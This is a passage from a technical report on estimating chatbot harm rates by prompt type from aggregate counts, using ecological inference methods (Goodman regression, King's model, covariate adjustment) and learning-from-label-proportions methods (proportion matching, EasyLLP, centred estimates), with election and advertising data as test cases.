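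Goodman warned against using group figures as a routine substitute for data on individuals. According to Cho and Manski, he wanted to expose the regression's strong assumption that members of a group behave alike wherever they live. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that a somewhat weaker assumption is enough, namely that any variation in the rates from batch to batch is unrelated to the batch's composition or size.

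That condition failed badly in the 1968 American presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist candidate George Wallace did best in counties with many black residents, so a regression would suggest that black voters supported him. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of black respondents who had voted reported choosing Wallace. White voters were more likely to support him where they had more black neighbours. In South Carolina, Wallace tended to do worse in counties with a larger share of black residents.

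King's 1997 model combines the regression with the Duncan–Davis limits. In week one of the example, any pair of rates that satisfies 0.1a + 0.9b = 1.9 per 10,000 is possible. Plotted as (a, b), these pairs form a line segment from (19, 0) to (0, 2.1), and every other batch has its own segment. King assumed the true pairs cluster around one point in a bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate is below 0 or above 100%. His program finds the distribution that best fits all the segments and uses it to estimate where on each segment the true pair lies. It gives possible rates for every batch as well as overall rates.

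Because the model uses the same distribution whatever a batch's composition, it is open to the same bias as Goodman's regression. In simulations that Cho and Manski cite, the two methods nearly always gave almost identical estimates.

David Freedman and three colleagues tested King's method on data with known answers in a 1998 review, republished as *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2012). The method's estimates were far from the truth and no better than regression estimates. Both methods did worse than the "neighborhood model", which assumes that people in the same precinct vote alike whatever their ethnic group. If a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes in a precinct where 100 of the 500 voters are Hispanic, this model attributes 18 of the votes to Hispanic voters.

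The neighborhood model also fits the two-week example perfectly. It gives advice and everything else the same rate within each week, 1.9 per 10,000 in week one and 2.8 in week two. The counts alone can't show whether this is right or whether advice is ten times as dangerous. Cho and Manski make the same point with two precincts. If each racial group's support for the Democrat was the same in both precincts, 19% of black voters chose the Democrat. If race made no difference within a precinct, their support was 60% in one and 51% in the other.

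King objected to the review, and Freedman and his colleagues answered in *Rejoinder to King* (2012), from the same collection. They accepted that his method works when its assumptions hold, but objected that the checks he recommended don't distinguish the cases where it works from those where it fails. In *Ignoramus, Ignorabimus? On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference* (2008), Elff and colleagues thought it premature to reject such methods altogether. They agreed that statistical tests can't confirm the assumptions but argued that analysts can put limits on the possible error.

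### Adjusting for what else changed

If something else changes along with the composition, an analyst who has measured it can try to adjust for it. In the two-country example, comparing batches only within the same country removes the bias. For harm counts in general, the variables to adjust for, called covariates, might include the model version, the product, the country and whether users are adults. The analyst then assumes that among batches with the same covariates, each type's harm rate is unrelated to the composition.

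McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, developed a method for using many covariates at once. Applied to harm counts, it would start with a regression that predicts each batch's harm rate from its composition and covariates, allowing the rate for each type to depend on the covariates. The regression then predicts what the harm rate would be if every conversation in the batch were about advice. The method also calculates a weight for each batch, chosen so that a weighted average of the observed harm rates would estimate the rate for advice. It then uses the regression's errors, weighted in the same way, to correct the predictions. With enough batches, the estimate is accurate if either the regression or the weights have the correct form, as long as the covariates capture everything relevant.

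In 1,000 simulated datasets with 500 areas each, the method had a typical error of 1.3 percentage points. Goodman's regression without covariates had an error of 5.4 points, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the truth only 31% of the time. Adding the same covariates to an ordinary regression reduced the error to 1.4 points, so most of the gain came from the covariates. The true relationships in this simulation were simple enough for an ordinary regression to capture.

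In further simulations, the error grew substantially with the number of groups but barely increased with the number of covariates. A developer's analyst would therefore do better to start with a few broad prompt types and many facts about each batch than with dozens of narrow types.

Adjustment works only if composition varies in ways the covariates don't explain. In the two-week example, the model version and the share of advice changed at the same time, so adjusting for the version leaves only one week for each model and nothing to compare. Weeks when the share of advice changed but the model did not would solve the problem. Kuriwaki and McCartan describe the same conflict in the Wallace election. Adjusting for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860 would make the assumption more believable, but that share predicts the county's proportion of black voters so closely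 that the estimates would become very unstable.

### Tests against known answers

Some American states publish voter files that record each person's race and party, so researchers can make estimates from precinct totals alone and then check them against the files. Kuriwaki and McCartan did this for 5.1 million voters in 2,465 North Carolina precincts. The table gives the percentage of each racial group registered as Democrats. The last column shows McCartan and Kuriwaki's method, with covariates such as income, education and distance to a city.

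| Group | True figure | Goodman | King | With covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.5% | 17.5% | 13.8% | 17.6% |
| Black | 73.8% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Hispanic | 33.2% | 8.1% | 85.9% | 28.7% |

Every method exaggerated the difference between white and black voters. The true gap was 54 percentage points, and King's model estimated it at 72. Black voters in mostly black precincts were more likely to be Democrats than black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the line's value at 100%.

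Estimates for an uncommon prompt type could be far off, as they were for Hispanic voters. Hispanic voters made up 5% of the total and no more than 27% of any precinct, so the methods had to extrapolate far beyond the data. Goodman's regression and King's model missed in opposite directions, by 25 and 53 points, yet both reported small standard errors. The regression result was 8.1% with a standard error of 0.3 points, which on its own would have given a reader no reason to doubt it.

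A rare outcome also caused problems. The researchers tested a popular model by Ori Rosen and colleagues that handles several outcomes at once. When they grouped Libertarians, who were 0.6% of voters, with independents, the model estimated that 83% of black voters were Democrats. When they made Libertarians a separate category, the estimate fell to 42%. Someone using this model to split conversations into harmless, moderately harmful and severely harmful should expect similar problems, since severe harm is usually even rarer.

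McCartan and Kuriwaki had more success with 1,759 precincts around Miami. Plain regression overestimated Republican registration by nine points among both white and Hispanic voters, and it gave negative figures for black and Asian voters. With all the covariates, the error fell to 2 points for white voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for black voters. One important covariate was the share of Hispanic residents of Cuban origin. In areas where most Hispanic voters were of Cuban origin, 40% of Hispanic voters were Republicans, compared with 24% elsewhere. A harm report would need an equally informative covariate, and its readers would have to know which one to request.

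Estimates for single precincts were less accurate, with typical errors of 7 points for white voters and 14 for Asian voters. Estimates of a prompt type's harm rate in a particular week would probably also be less accurate than estimates of its average over a year.

The closest parallel to harm may be "ticket splitting", which means voting for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's candidate for Congress. It is fairly rare, and ordinary election results don't show who does it. Kuriwaki and McCartan used anonymous records of individual ballots from 2020 and found that the true rate was 5.2% among people who voted for a major-party presidential candidate. In 63 congressional districts, the methods tended to underestimate the rates, often by two or three percentage points. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican candidate for the House.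 The regression estimated 9% for Biden's voters and 102% for Donald Trump's.

The underestimate arose because people split their tickets least in precincts that strongly favoured their own party, and these precincts again have the most influence on the line. Covariates helped only a little, because ticket-splitting depended on the precinct's composition itself. The same could happen with a chatbot. For example, if a mental health product has mostly distressed users but also better safeguards, distressed users would look safer overall than they are.

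### Ranges from weaker assumptions

Analysts who don't trust a single estimate can narrow the Duncan–Davis limits instead. Jiang, King and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, let each group's rate vary linearly with the group's share of the population. They tested the method on 8,430 datasets with known answers. For the 88% of datasets that met a proposed rule, the ranges were about 44% narrower on average and still contained the true value about 99% of the time. For the rest, the method uses the original limits. If week one's range for advice shrank by 44%, it would still be about 11 per 10,000 wide.

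In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) assume only the direction of a difference. The difference can be between two groups in the same area, or between members of the same group in areas with different compositions. They applied the approach to Covid-19 vaccination rates among Republicans and Democrats.

In the two-week example, an analyst might be confident that advice is at least as risky as everything else. The rate for advice must then be at least the overall rate, so its range in week one becomes 1.9 to 19 per 10,000. If the analyst also assumes that neither type became safer in week two, when advice was more common, the upper limit falls to 10 per 10,000, because any higher rate for advice in week one would imply more than 280 harmful conversations in week two.

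This range is more reliable when the model changes. With the update that raised the week-two count to 320, the same reasoning puts the week-one rate for advice between 1.9 and 13.6, which includes the true rate of 10. The misleading estimate of 13.6 is now the upper limit. But the range depends on assuming the right direction of change. If the update had made the chatbot safer, the assumption would have been false and the range might not have included the true rate. Accounting for chance variation in the counts would also widen the range somewhat.

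McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a way to ask how strong a missing covariate would have to be to overturn a result. The largest possible bias is a product of four terms:

largest bias = ρ × S × C_γ × C_α

The analyst can calculate the scale S from the data. C_γ measures how much of the remaining variation in the outcome the missing covariate explains, and C_α measures roughly the same for the composition. The correlation ρ is at most 1, so setting it to 1 gives the worst case. Analysts can't measure the strength of a missing covariate, but they can compare it with the covariates they have. In North Carolina, leaving out any one known covariate would have shifted the gap between white and black voters by less than 10 points, and the researchers couldn't think of a missing factor strong enough to erase the gap. In the Wallace election, leaving out the state could have produced a bias of nearly 100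 points.

An analyst inside the company could do this with model versions and countries, if the reports covered enough batches. Public readers usually have too few batches to estimate any of these terms.

### Assumptions that harm reports are likely to break

The rates for prompt types probably don't stay constant for long enough. The share of writing among ChatGPT requests fell from 34% to 21%, which is enough to help solve the equations, but the change took about two years, and OpenAI replaced its models several times in that period. Anthropic's user feedback data also showed harm becoming more common within topics over a single year. Shorter periods make it easier to hold the model fixed, but the mix of prompts changes less, so the estimates are noisier.

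An analyst who can choose the batches could compare products instead of weeks. Suppose advice made up 5% of conversations in a coding tool and 60% in a companion app, with 1,000,000 conversations in each and the same rates as in the two-week example. The standard error for advice would fall from 1.9 to about 0.4 per 10,000. But the two products' users may differ in other ways, so their requests for advice may not be equally risky, and no amount of traffic would remove the resulting bias.

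The harm count and the composition also have to cover the same traffic. OpenAI published its harm figures and its usage figures for different periods. It reported harm for both users and messages, while a composition may count only messages or conversations. A person who asks one question about a recipe and another about self-harm belongs to two prompt types, and so does a single conversation that covers both. Anthropic's tool puts even a mixed conversation in a single cluster. If harm tends to occur in the part that the cluster doesn't reflect, the equations will assign it to the wrong type.

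Classifier errors add to these problems. At a specificity of 99.9%, false flags among advice conversations would be about as common as real harm is in the two-week example. The analyst can subtract these false flags if specificity is the same for all types, because they then raise every estimated rate by about the same amount, but they distort the comparison if specificity differs between types. Changing the classifier between batches has the same effect on the equations as changing the model, and an analyst might easily mistake it for a change in how people use the chatbot or how well the chatbot behaves.

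Most public readers can at best calculate the Duncan–Davis limits, and only when a developer publishes a harm count and the share of each prompt type for the same traffic. The developer's analysts could use regression with covariates, since even strict privacy rules may let them see totals for hundreds of combinations of week, country and product. An auditor could send prompts of each type to the model to check whether the estimated rates are plausible, though the test prompts might not resemble what users send.

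A business customer with full logs is in a better position than most because it can calculate the exact composition of its traffic, note when the developer changes the model, and set up a new equation with each monthly count. Twelve counts a year would be enough to estimate harm rates for only a few prompt types. But the customer can read every prompt, so instead of sorting prompts into types, it can look for any feature, such as length or particular words, that goes along with higher counts.

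## Learning from label proportions when batches are random

Random batches differ by chance in the prompts they contain, so an analyst who can see the prompts can check whether batches with more of a certain kind of prompt also have more harm. Without seeing the prompts, an analyst can learn only the base rate from the counts.

Suppose 10% of a company's prompts ask for personal advice. The harm rate is 5.5% for advice and 0.5% for everything else, so the base rate is 1%. In random batches of 100, the number of advice prompts averages 10, with a standard deviation of 3. The expected harm count is 1.15 in a batch with 13 advice prompts and 0.85 in a batch with 7. Actual counts vary by about 1 from batch to batch, so a difference this small can't be detected in a few batches. With about 4,300 batches, or 430,000 conversations, the analyst could estimate the gap between the two harm rates with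 a standard error of half a percentage point. If every conversation were labeled, about 21,000 would give the same standard error.

In this example, the analyst already suspected that advice was linked to harm. Methods for learning from label proportions (LLP) search the text for whatever features correlate with harm.

### The task

The analyst has n prompts, divided at random into batches of k. Each prompt x has a hidden harm label y. For each batch, the analyst sees the prompts and the share of harmful conversations:

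α = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_k) / k

The theory treats each prompt-label pair as an independent draw from one unchanging population, so it assumes that neither the model nor the users' habits change while the data accumulate.

The analyst wants a predictor h, a function that takes a prompt x and returns an estimate of its harm rate η(x). The analyst chooses h from a class of candidates, such as all settings of a particular neural network. A loss function scores each estimate against the true label y. Square loss is (y − h(x))². Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that h gave to y, so it is large for confident mistakes.

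A good predictor has a low average loss on single conversations, including new ones. Most of the theory concerns the excess loss, which is a predictor's average loss minus that of the best candidate in the class. This loss is hard to estimate because the analyst sees only totals, never individual labels.

### Proportion matching

The obvious approach, called proportion matching, is to choose the predictor whose average over each batch comes closest to the reported share. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) proves that a predictor that matches the shares in enough batches will also do well on new batches. In the paper's formula, the number of batches that is enough grows only slowly with batch size. For a fairly simple class of rules and a tolerance of ten percentage points, going from batches of 100 to batches of 1,000 raises it by about a quarter.

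A rule can match every batch total and still mislabel individual members. In the extreme case where half the members of every batch are positive, a rule that gives every member the wrong label still matches every total.

Yu and colleagues also showed that a yes-or-no rule that matches every batch's total makes few mistakes when nearly all the members of each batch have the same label. If 1% of each batch is harmful, the rule must classify at least 98% of the prompts correctly. But this guarantee is almost no help in finding harmful prompts. If each batch of 100 contains one harmful prompt, a rule could flag one harmless prompt per batch instead, matching every total with 98% accuracy while missing every harmful prompt.

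If the label depends only on the prompt, a wrong rule is unlikely to match the totals of many random batches. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) used an argument about odd and even numbers in *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions*. A yes-or-no rule matches a batch's total only if it makes as many false flags as misses, so its number of mistakes must be even. If a rule is wrong about 1% of prompts, the number of mistakes in a random batch of 100 is odd about 43% of the time. The rule therefore gets at least about 43% of the totals wrong, and the analyst can reject it. When one of the candidate rules is perfect, the number of batches needed to find a nearly perfect one grows only with the logarithm of the batch size.

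Proportion matching can fail when no rule in the class is perfect. Li and colleagues constructed an example with two prompts. Prompt A makes up two-thirds of the traffic and is harmful half the time, while prompt B makes up the rest and is always harmful. The analyst must choose to flag either only A or only B. Flagging B is better because it is wrong one-third of the time, while flagging A is wrong two-thirds of the time.

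Two-thirds of all conversations are harmful and two-thirds of all prompts are A, so a rule that flags A gets the totals about right while flagging many of the wrong conversations. In batches of 100, the average squared gap between the flagged share and the harmful share is about 0.007 for A and 0.113 for B. An analyst who compares only totals would wrongly choose A, and collecting more batches would only make them more confident in that choice.

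Li and colleagues traced the problem to a bias they could calculate. For a yes-or-no rule in random batches:

k × (average squared gap) = error rate + (k − 1) × (share flagged − base rate)²

The last term penalises a rule for flagging too much or too little overall, and the penalty grows with the batch size. The analyst can estimate and subtract it. For the rule that flags B in batches of 100, the left-hand side is 11.33 and the penalty is 99 × (1/3)², or 11. Subtracting leaves 0.33, the correct error rate. For the rule that flags A, the penalty is zero, and the result is 0.67.

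Predictors that output probabilities avoid this failure if their class contains the true harm rates η(x). Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* that, in this case, proportion matching by square loss or log loss finds those rates given unlimited random batches. In the example above, it would select a predictor that answers 50% for A and 100% for B, if the class included one.

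Their paper also includes a case where the model class is too limited. The data form two clusters on opposite sides of zero, with a positive rate of about 73% in one and 98% in the other. The researchers trained a simple logistic model on 100,000 cases in batches of 500. This model has to predict less than 50% on one side whenever it predicts more than 50% on the other, so it can't represent both rates. As training went on, the model matched the totals better while its predictions for single cases got worse, so the fit to the totals alone would not have revealed the problem.

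### EasyLLP

Busa-Fekete and colleagues proposed an alternative, EasyLLP, which estimates the loss on individual cases directly. It replaces each hidden label with a number calculated from the batch total.

Consider one prompt x in a random batch of k. Its own expected contribution to the harm count is η(x). The other k − 1 prompts have nothing to do with x, so each contributes the base rate p on average. The expected harm count, given that x is in the batch, is therefore:

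expected value of kα = η(x) + (k − 1)p

Subtracting the others' share leaves η(x). This gives the corrected label:

corrected label = kα − (k − 1)p

The corrected label is the batch's harm count minus the expected number of harmful conversations among the other conversations in the batch. On average, it equals the prompt's harm rate. The analyst doesn't need to know p in advance, because the average of α over all batches is a good estimate of it.

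With k = 100 and p = 1%, the other 99 members are expected to produce 0.99 harmful conversations. Each member's corrected label is therefore 2 − 0.99 = 1.01 if the batch has two harmful conversations, and −0.99 if it has none. All 100 members receive the same label, although at most a few of them caused any harm. For example, a harmless prompt gets 1.01 whenever two other members of its batch produce harmful conversations.

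The correction works only when averaged over many batches. Suppose a prompt with a harm rate of 10% appears in many different batches of 100. The analyst would need about 10,700 appearances to estimate its rate with a standard error of one percentage point, compared with 900 if each appearance had its own label.

EasyLLP trains a predictor by using the corrected label as a weight, w. The estimated loss for a prompt is w times the loss if the prompt were harmful, plus 1 − w times the loss if it were harmless. This estimate is right on average, even though w can be negative or greater than 1. The same weighting works for the gradients used to adjust a neural network, so an engineer can add EasyLLP to an existing training program by changing little more than the loss function.

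In the first version of the paper, Busa-Fekete and colleagues derived this formula from random labels. They imagined giving each member of a batch a label of 1 with probability α, then correcting for the fact that most of these labels belong to other members. The variance of that estimate grows with k². If α itself replaces the random draw, the variance grows with k, so estimates from large batches are still very noisy.

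### Centring the estimate

Much of EasyLLP's noise carries no information about the predictor. The predictor's loss on x is a(x) + y·d(x), where a(x) is the loss if the conversation is harmless and d(x) is the extra loss if it is harmful. With square loss, a(x) is h(x)² and d(x) is 1 − 2h(x). When harm is uncommon and the predictor gives low probabilities, d(x) is close to 1 for nearly every prompt, so EasyLLP's estimate for a batch rises and falls with the harm count, whichever prompts the batch contains.

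Applebaum and colleagues remove this movement by measuring both quantities as departures from their averages. If ā and d̄ are the averages of a(x) and d(x) over all prompts, their estimate of the loss from one batch is:

ā + p·d̄ + (α − p) × (d(x₁) + … + d(x_k) − k·d̄)

The first two terms give the average loss that the predictor would have if harm were unrelated to its predictions. The last term corrects for any relationship between them. It is positive when a batch has more harm than usual and more prompts on which harm would give the predictor a high loss, or when it has less harm and fewer such prompts. The analyst can calculate ā and d̄ from the prompts without any labels.

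The estimate is right on average, like EasyLLP's, but its variance has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the batch size k. As k grows, the harm share α strays less from p and the sum in the last bracket strays more from its average, and these two effects cancel.

In the advice example, a predictor that gives the correct rates of 5.5% and 0.5% has a true average square loss of 0.0097. The table shows what each method would estimate from a single batch of 100 with 13 advice prompts, assuming the analyst knows the base rate.

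| Harm count | EasyLLP | Centred estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.967 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.987 | 0.007 |

Over many random batches, EasyLLP's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.98, compared with about 0.003 for the centred estimate. This comparison somewhat overstates EasyLLP's disadvantage, because analysts mostly need to know which of two predictors is better, and Li and colleagues showed that much of the noise cancels when EasyLLP scores both on the same batches. But the noise from a difference in their average predictions remains, and candidates often differ in this way early in training.

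*Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) had already used centring for square loss. Its version compares a batch's actual deviation from the usual harm count with the predicted deviation. In a simulation with about a million cases, the variances of the EasyLLP estimate and Li and colleagues' estimate grew in proportion to the batch size. The variance of the centred estimate stayed at about 0.034 for most batch sizes and rose to 0.055 at 256. It rose because the researchers, as a practical shortcut, estimated the average prediction from groups of 1,024 cases, leaving out the batch in question, so larger batches left fewer cases to average.

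Applebaum and colleagues extended the idea to almost any loss function, including log loss. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few extreme cases can distort an average. For their proofs, they divided the batches into groups, averaged the loss within each group and took the median of the averages. They compared every pair of predictors this way and eliminated the losers. For their experiments, they used ordinary neural network training instead.

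### How much data the methods need

The theoretical guarantees bound the excess loss in terms of the number of prompts n and the batch size k. The last column of the table gives the number of prompts needed for an excess loss of 0.01 with batches of 100. These numbers ignore constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparing rows.

| Data and method | Excess loss shrinks like | Prompts needed |
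|---|---|---|
| Individual labels | 1/√n | 10,000 |
| EasyLLP | k/√n | 100 million |
| Centred estimate | √(k/n) | 1 million |
| Individual labels, true rates in the class | 1/n | 100 |
| Centred estimate, true rates in the class | k/n | 10,000 |

Under EasyLLP's guarantee, doubling the batch size quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same accuracy. With the centred estimate, it only doubles that number, so the number of batches needed stays the same. Each batch then gives roughly as much information as one labelled conversation, whether it contains 10 prompts or 1,000. The constants can shift this somewhat. In the advice example, 4,300 batches gave as much information as 21,000 labels, or about five labels per batch.

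If the class contains the true harm rates, halving the excess loss takes twice as many prompts instead of four times as many. Li and colleagues proved an earlier guarantee of this kind, but their bound scales as k³/n and assumes that each prompt always has the same label. That assumption could hold for labels on what users write, but not for labels on replies that vary between attempts. The guarantees in the last row allow η(x) to take any value. For log loss, they also require predictions to stay away from 0% and 100%, and they weaken as predictions approach those limits, which is a drawback when most true rates are close to zero.

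No method can do much better than k/n in general. Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2025) proved this by considering an analyst who has to choose between two predictors, one of which is correct. If the two predict different amounts of harm overall, the grand total is enough to choose between them, and batching doesn't make the choice harder. The choice is hard when both predict the same total but from different prompts, because the analyst then has to rely on chance differences between batches. If β is the average squared difference between the two predictors, there are cases where every method needs a number of prompts proportional to k/β.

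The advice example shows how small β can be. A predictor that gives every prompt 1% predicts the same total as the correct predictor, and the average squared difference between them is 0.000225. With batches of 100, k/β is about 440,000 prompts, close to the 430,000 in the earlier calculation. The table's target of 0.01 would be far too loose here, since the predictor that gives every prompt 1% would meet it.

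### Experiments

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on standard datasets with known labels. They shuffle the records into batches and hide the individual labels. Yu and colleagues used records of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census to predict who earned more than $50,000. With random batches, the error fell as the number of batches grew. Larger batches made the results vary more from run to run because the training program was more likely to settle on a poor solution.

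Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested EasyLLP on the same census data, on handwritten digits (odd or even), on small photographs (animals or machines) and on data from particle physics. They compared it with proportion matching and two older methods, MeanMap and one by Gabriel Dulac-Arnold and colleagues. MeanMap estimates the average features of each class and works only with linear models. The latter assigns labels that fit both the totals and the predictor's current predictions. It often did very well with small batches, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain batch size. With large batches, either EasyLLP or proportion matching always did best. Proportion matching did best on both image datasets when the researchers used a powerful network, but it deteriorated faster than EasyLLP when the model was too simple or the labels were noisy. This fits the theory, since a powerful network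 is more likely to be able to represent the true rates.

Li and colleagues repeated the image tests with batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 and trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 20. EasyLLP kept up with the other methods at first but then began to overfit, learning the noise in its training data. By the end, proportion matching and their own corrected version of it were about equally good, and both did better than EasyLLP. In one test, the correction mainly saved time, because uncorrected proportion matching stayed near its starting point for about 25 passes, while the corrected version began to improve much sooner.

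Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2025) report the clearest advantage for centring. On the same four datasets, their method had the highest accuracy at every batch size tested, up to 512, and at every training length. Its lead was largest when training was short.

Applebaum and colleagues got more mixed results when they measured log loss instead of accuracy. They compared their centred estimate with EasyLLP and proportion matching on five versions of the standard tasks. Proportion matching did best with small batches. The centred estimate did best with larger ones, except on the digits, which are easy enough for a network to get nearly all of them right. At 2,048 cases per batch, no method learned anything useful on these datasets.

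They also ran a test closer to a working service, using the advertising company Criteo's records of which ads people clicked. The program predicted the clicks in each block of 65,536 cases before learning from that block's totals. It estimated the base rate separately for each block because the click rate changed over time. Proportion matching again did well with small batches, while the centred estimate was much better with large ones. With batches of 2,048, the centred estimate stayed ahead throughout the run.

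These experiments probably make LLP look easier than it would be with harm counts. Even their rarest label, photographs of cats, made up 10% of cases. All the researchers except Yu and colleagues also chose settings such as the learning rate by checking which gave the best results on individually labelled test data, which an analyst who has only totals can't do. Yu and colleagues chose theirs by how well the results fit the totals.

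Estimates of the loss on single cases are a partial substitute. In the first version of the EasyLLP paper, the loss estimated from batches of 32 closely followed the true training loss over 200 passes, though with more noise. An analyst could set aside some batches and use them to choose the settings, ideally with the centred estimate. The logistic model's failure showed that the fit to the totals is a less reliable guide.

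### Which analysts could use these methods

The public can't use these methods because it doesn't see the prompts, and an auditor who can label the model's replies directly has little need for them.

The developer's own analyst could meet the assumptions if privacy rules let a program process the text of prompts but forbid linking a label to a single conversation. The analyst could then shuffle the conversations into small random batches. This should happen only once, because totals for reshuffled batches would gradually reveal individual labels. Applebaum and colleagues kept the same cases together throughout training for this reason. If the rules hide the text even from programs, the analyst would have to work with categories instead.

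A business customer has the prompts but depends on the developer for suitable batches. Suppose the tutoring company handles a million conversations a year and receives a harm count each month. It has twelve batches, which by the rough measure above are worth about twelve labelled conversations. If the developer instead shuffled the year's conversations into batches of 100 and told the company which conversations were in each, the company would have 10,000 batches. It could learn about as much by labelling 10,000 of its own conversations, if it trusted its own reading of the developer's rules. The batches would be more valuable when only the developer can apply the definition of harm, for example because it uses a secret classifier. The predictor would then learn to imitate that classifier, including its false flags.

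Shuffling a whole year together also mixes conversations from before and after each model update. The predictor would learn a prompt's average harm rate over the year, which may not be its rate under the current model. Busa-Fekete and colleagues list populations that change over time among the problems their theory doesn't yet cover. The company could avoid mixing models by shuffling only the conversations since the last update, but it would then have fewer batches.

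No developer has announced a service that returns counts for shuffled batches of a customer's conversations. Totals by month or product are easier to produce, but conversations differ between months and between products for reasons other than chance. EasyLLP's correction assumes that the other conversations in a batch have the average harm rate, so its estimates would be wrong for a month when students preparing for exams made the whole batch unusual.

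## Learning from label proportions when batches are not random

When batches are grouped by week, country, product or topic, EasyLLP's estimates can be far from the truth. Suppose the base rate is 1%, but 5% of the tutoring company's conversations are harmful in an exam week. In a batch of 100 conversations from that week, EasyLLP subtracts 0.99 from an average harm count of 5, so every prompt gets a corrected label of about 4, even though the prompts' true harm rates average 0.05. A prompt that students send only at exam time gets a label near 4 every time, so more data won't fix the error. With batches of 10,000, the label would be about 400.

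The centred estimate has the same weakness. When the prompts in a batch are similar, it attributes the link between each prompt and its neighbours' labels to the prompt itself. It therefore favours predictors that exaggerate differences in harm.

Proportion matching doesn't need random batches. As long as a prompt has the same harm rate in every batch, the true rates η(x) give the right expected count however the batches were formed.

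Structured batches can also be more informative, because they can differ at any size, while random batches become more alike as they grow. If 10% of all traffic is personal advice, its share in random batches of a million conversations varies by only about 0.03 percentage points. That share could easily vary by ten points between products or distant weeks.

### A benchmark made from advertising data

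Brahmbhatt, Pokala and colleagues (2023), in *LLP-Bench*, compared methods on both kinds of batch. They mainly used Criteo's record of 45 million online ads and whether anyone clicked on each one. They grouped the ads by pairs of features, so all the ads in a batch had the same values for both features. They discarded batches of fewer than 50 ads, which would give little privacy, and batches of more than 2,500, which would give little information. After this, 52 groupings each kept at least 30% of the ads.

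The table shows AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen clicked ad higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing gives 50%, and training on individual labels gave about 80%. The random batches contained 64 to 512 ads.

| Method | Random batches | Batches grouped by features |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion matching | 75.4–77.6% | 73.0–77.0% |
| EasyLLP | 70.1–75.7% | 64.6–71.6% |
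| MeanMap | 62.3–63.2% | 60.4–67.4% |

The two columns cover somewhat different ads, so small differences between them mean little. But EasyLLP lost more than proportion matching did, as the theory predicts. A version of proportion matching that penalizes different predictions for similar ads was the best method on 41 of the 52 groupings.

Predictors generally did better when the share of clicked ads varied more from batch to batch. In most groupings, that share had a standard deviation of 15 to 18 percentage points. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the standard deviation of the share of harmful conversations across batches can't exceed about 3 points.

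### If harmful prompts look alike in every batch

One way to use the differences between batches is to assume that only the share of harmful prompts changes. Under this assumption, harmful prompts have the same mix of contents in every batch, and so do harmless ones.

Suppose 1% of the tutoring company's conversations are harmful in May and 3% in June. Each has one prompt, and 10.4% of the prompts mention medication in May and 11.2% in June. Let q₁ be the share of harmful prompts that mention medication and q₀ the share of harmless ones that do:

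May: 0.01q₁ + 0.99q₀ = 0.104

June: 0.03q₁ + 0.97q₀ = 0.112

In the solution, 50% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless prompts mention medication. The analyst here uses known harm shares to solve for what the harmful prompts contain, whereas ecological regression uses similar equations to solve for the harm rates when the contents of the batches are known.

May's figures alone don't determine q₀. It would be 9.5% if every harmful prompt mentioned medication and 10.5% if none did, and both values fit the May total exactly.

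*On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this result. With one batch, no reweighting of the loss gives the correct average loss for every classifier. Two batches are enough if their harm shares differ and the analyst knows both shares, as well as the harm share in the traffic where the classifier will be used. *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (2021) extends the approach to any number of batches, at least two of which must have different shares. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) proposes a method that requires knowing only which of two batches has the larger share and estimates the shares from the data.

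Two batches are enough only if they are large and their harm shares are far enough apart. With 100,000 conversations in each month, the 50% estimate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the harm share had risen only from 1% to 1.2%, the standard error would be nearly 70 points.

The estimate is also very sensitive to the assumption. Suppose June includes a pharmacology exam, so 11% of harmless prompts mention medication that month instead of 10%. An analyst who doesn't know this would conclude that 98% of harmful prompts mention medication. Collecting more conversations would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

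MeanMap, which Novi Quadrianto and colleagues published in 2009, uses the same kind of equations to train a linear predictor. The predictor multiplies each feature of a prompt by a weight and adds the results to get a score z. Its log loss on a prompt with label y is:

log(1 + eᶻ) − yz

The analyst can average the first term over all prompts without labels. The average of the second term depends on the labels only through the base rate and the average features of harmful prompts, such as the 50% that mention medication. MeanMap estimates those average features from the batches and then finds the weights that minimise the loss. It assumes that the average harmful prompt and the average harmless prompt are the same in every batch, which Patrini, Nock and colleagues (2014) call restrictive in *(Almost) No Label No Cry*.

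### Treating the batch as a noisy label

Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, make the same assumption but allow more flexible predictors. They pair up batches, then label every case in the batch with the higher share of positives as positive and every case in the other as negative. In the tutoring example, they would label all June prompts harmful and all May prompts harmless. Nearly all the "harmful" labels would be wrong, but the harm shares show how many labels are wrong in each month. They use these error rates to correct the loss, so that on average it equals the loss with true labels.

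The correction divides by the gap between the two shares, so the estimate becomes noisier as the shares get closer. With many pairs, the best weight for each is proportional to the square of its gap. A pair whose shares differ by two percentage points gets four times the weight of an equally large pair whose shares differ by one.

Scott and Zhang proved that the method approaches the lowest possible balanced error as the amount of data grows. Balanced error is the average of the error rates on positive and negative cases. The guarantee is weak when harm is rare. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a classifier with a 5% error rate on both kinds has a balanced error of only 5%, but about 98% of its flags are false. Lu and colleagues argue that when one class is this rare, the problem is detection or retrieval, not ordinary classification.

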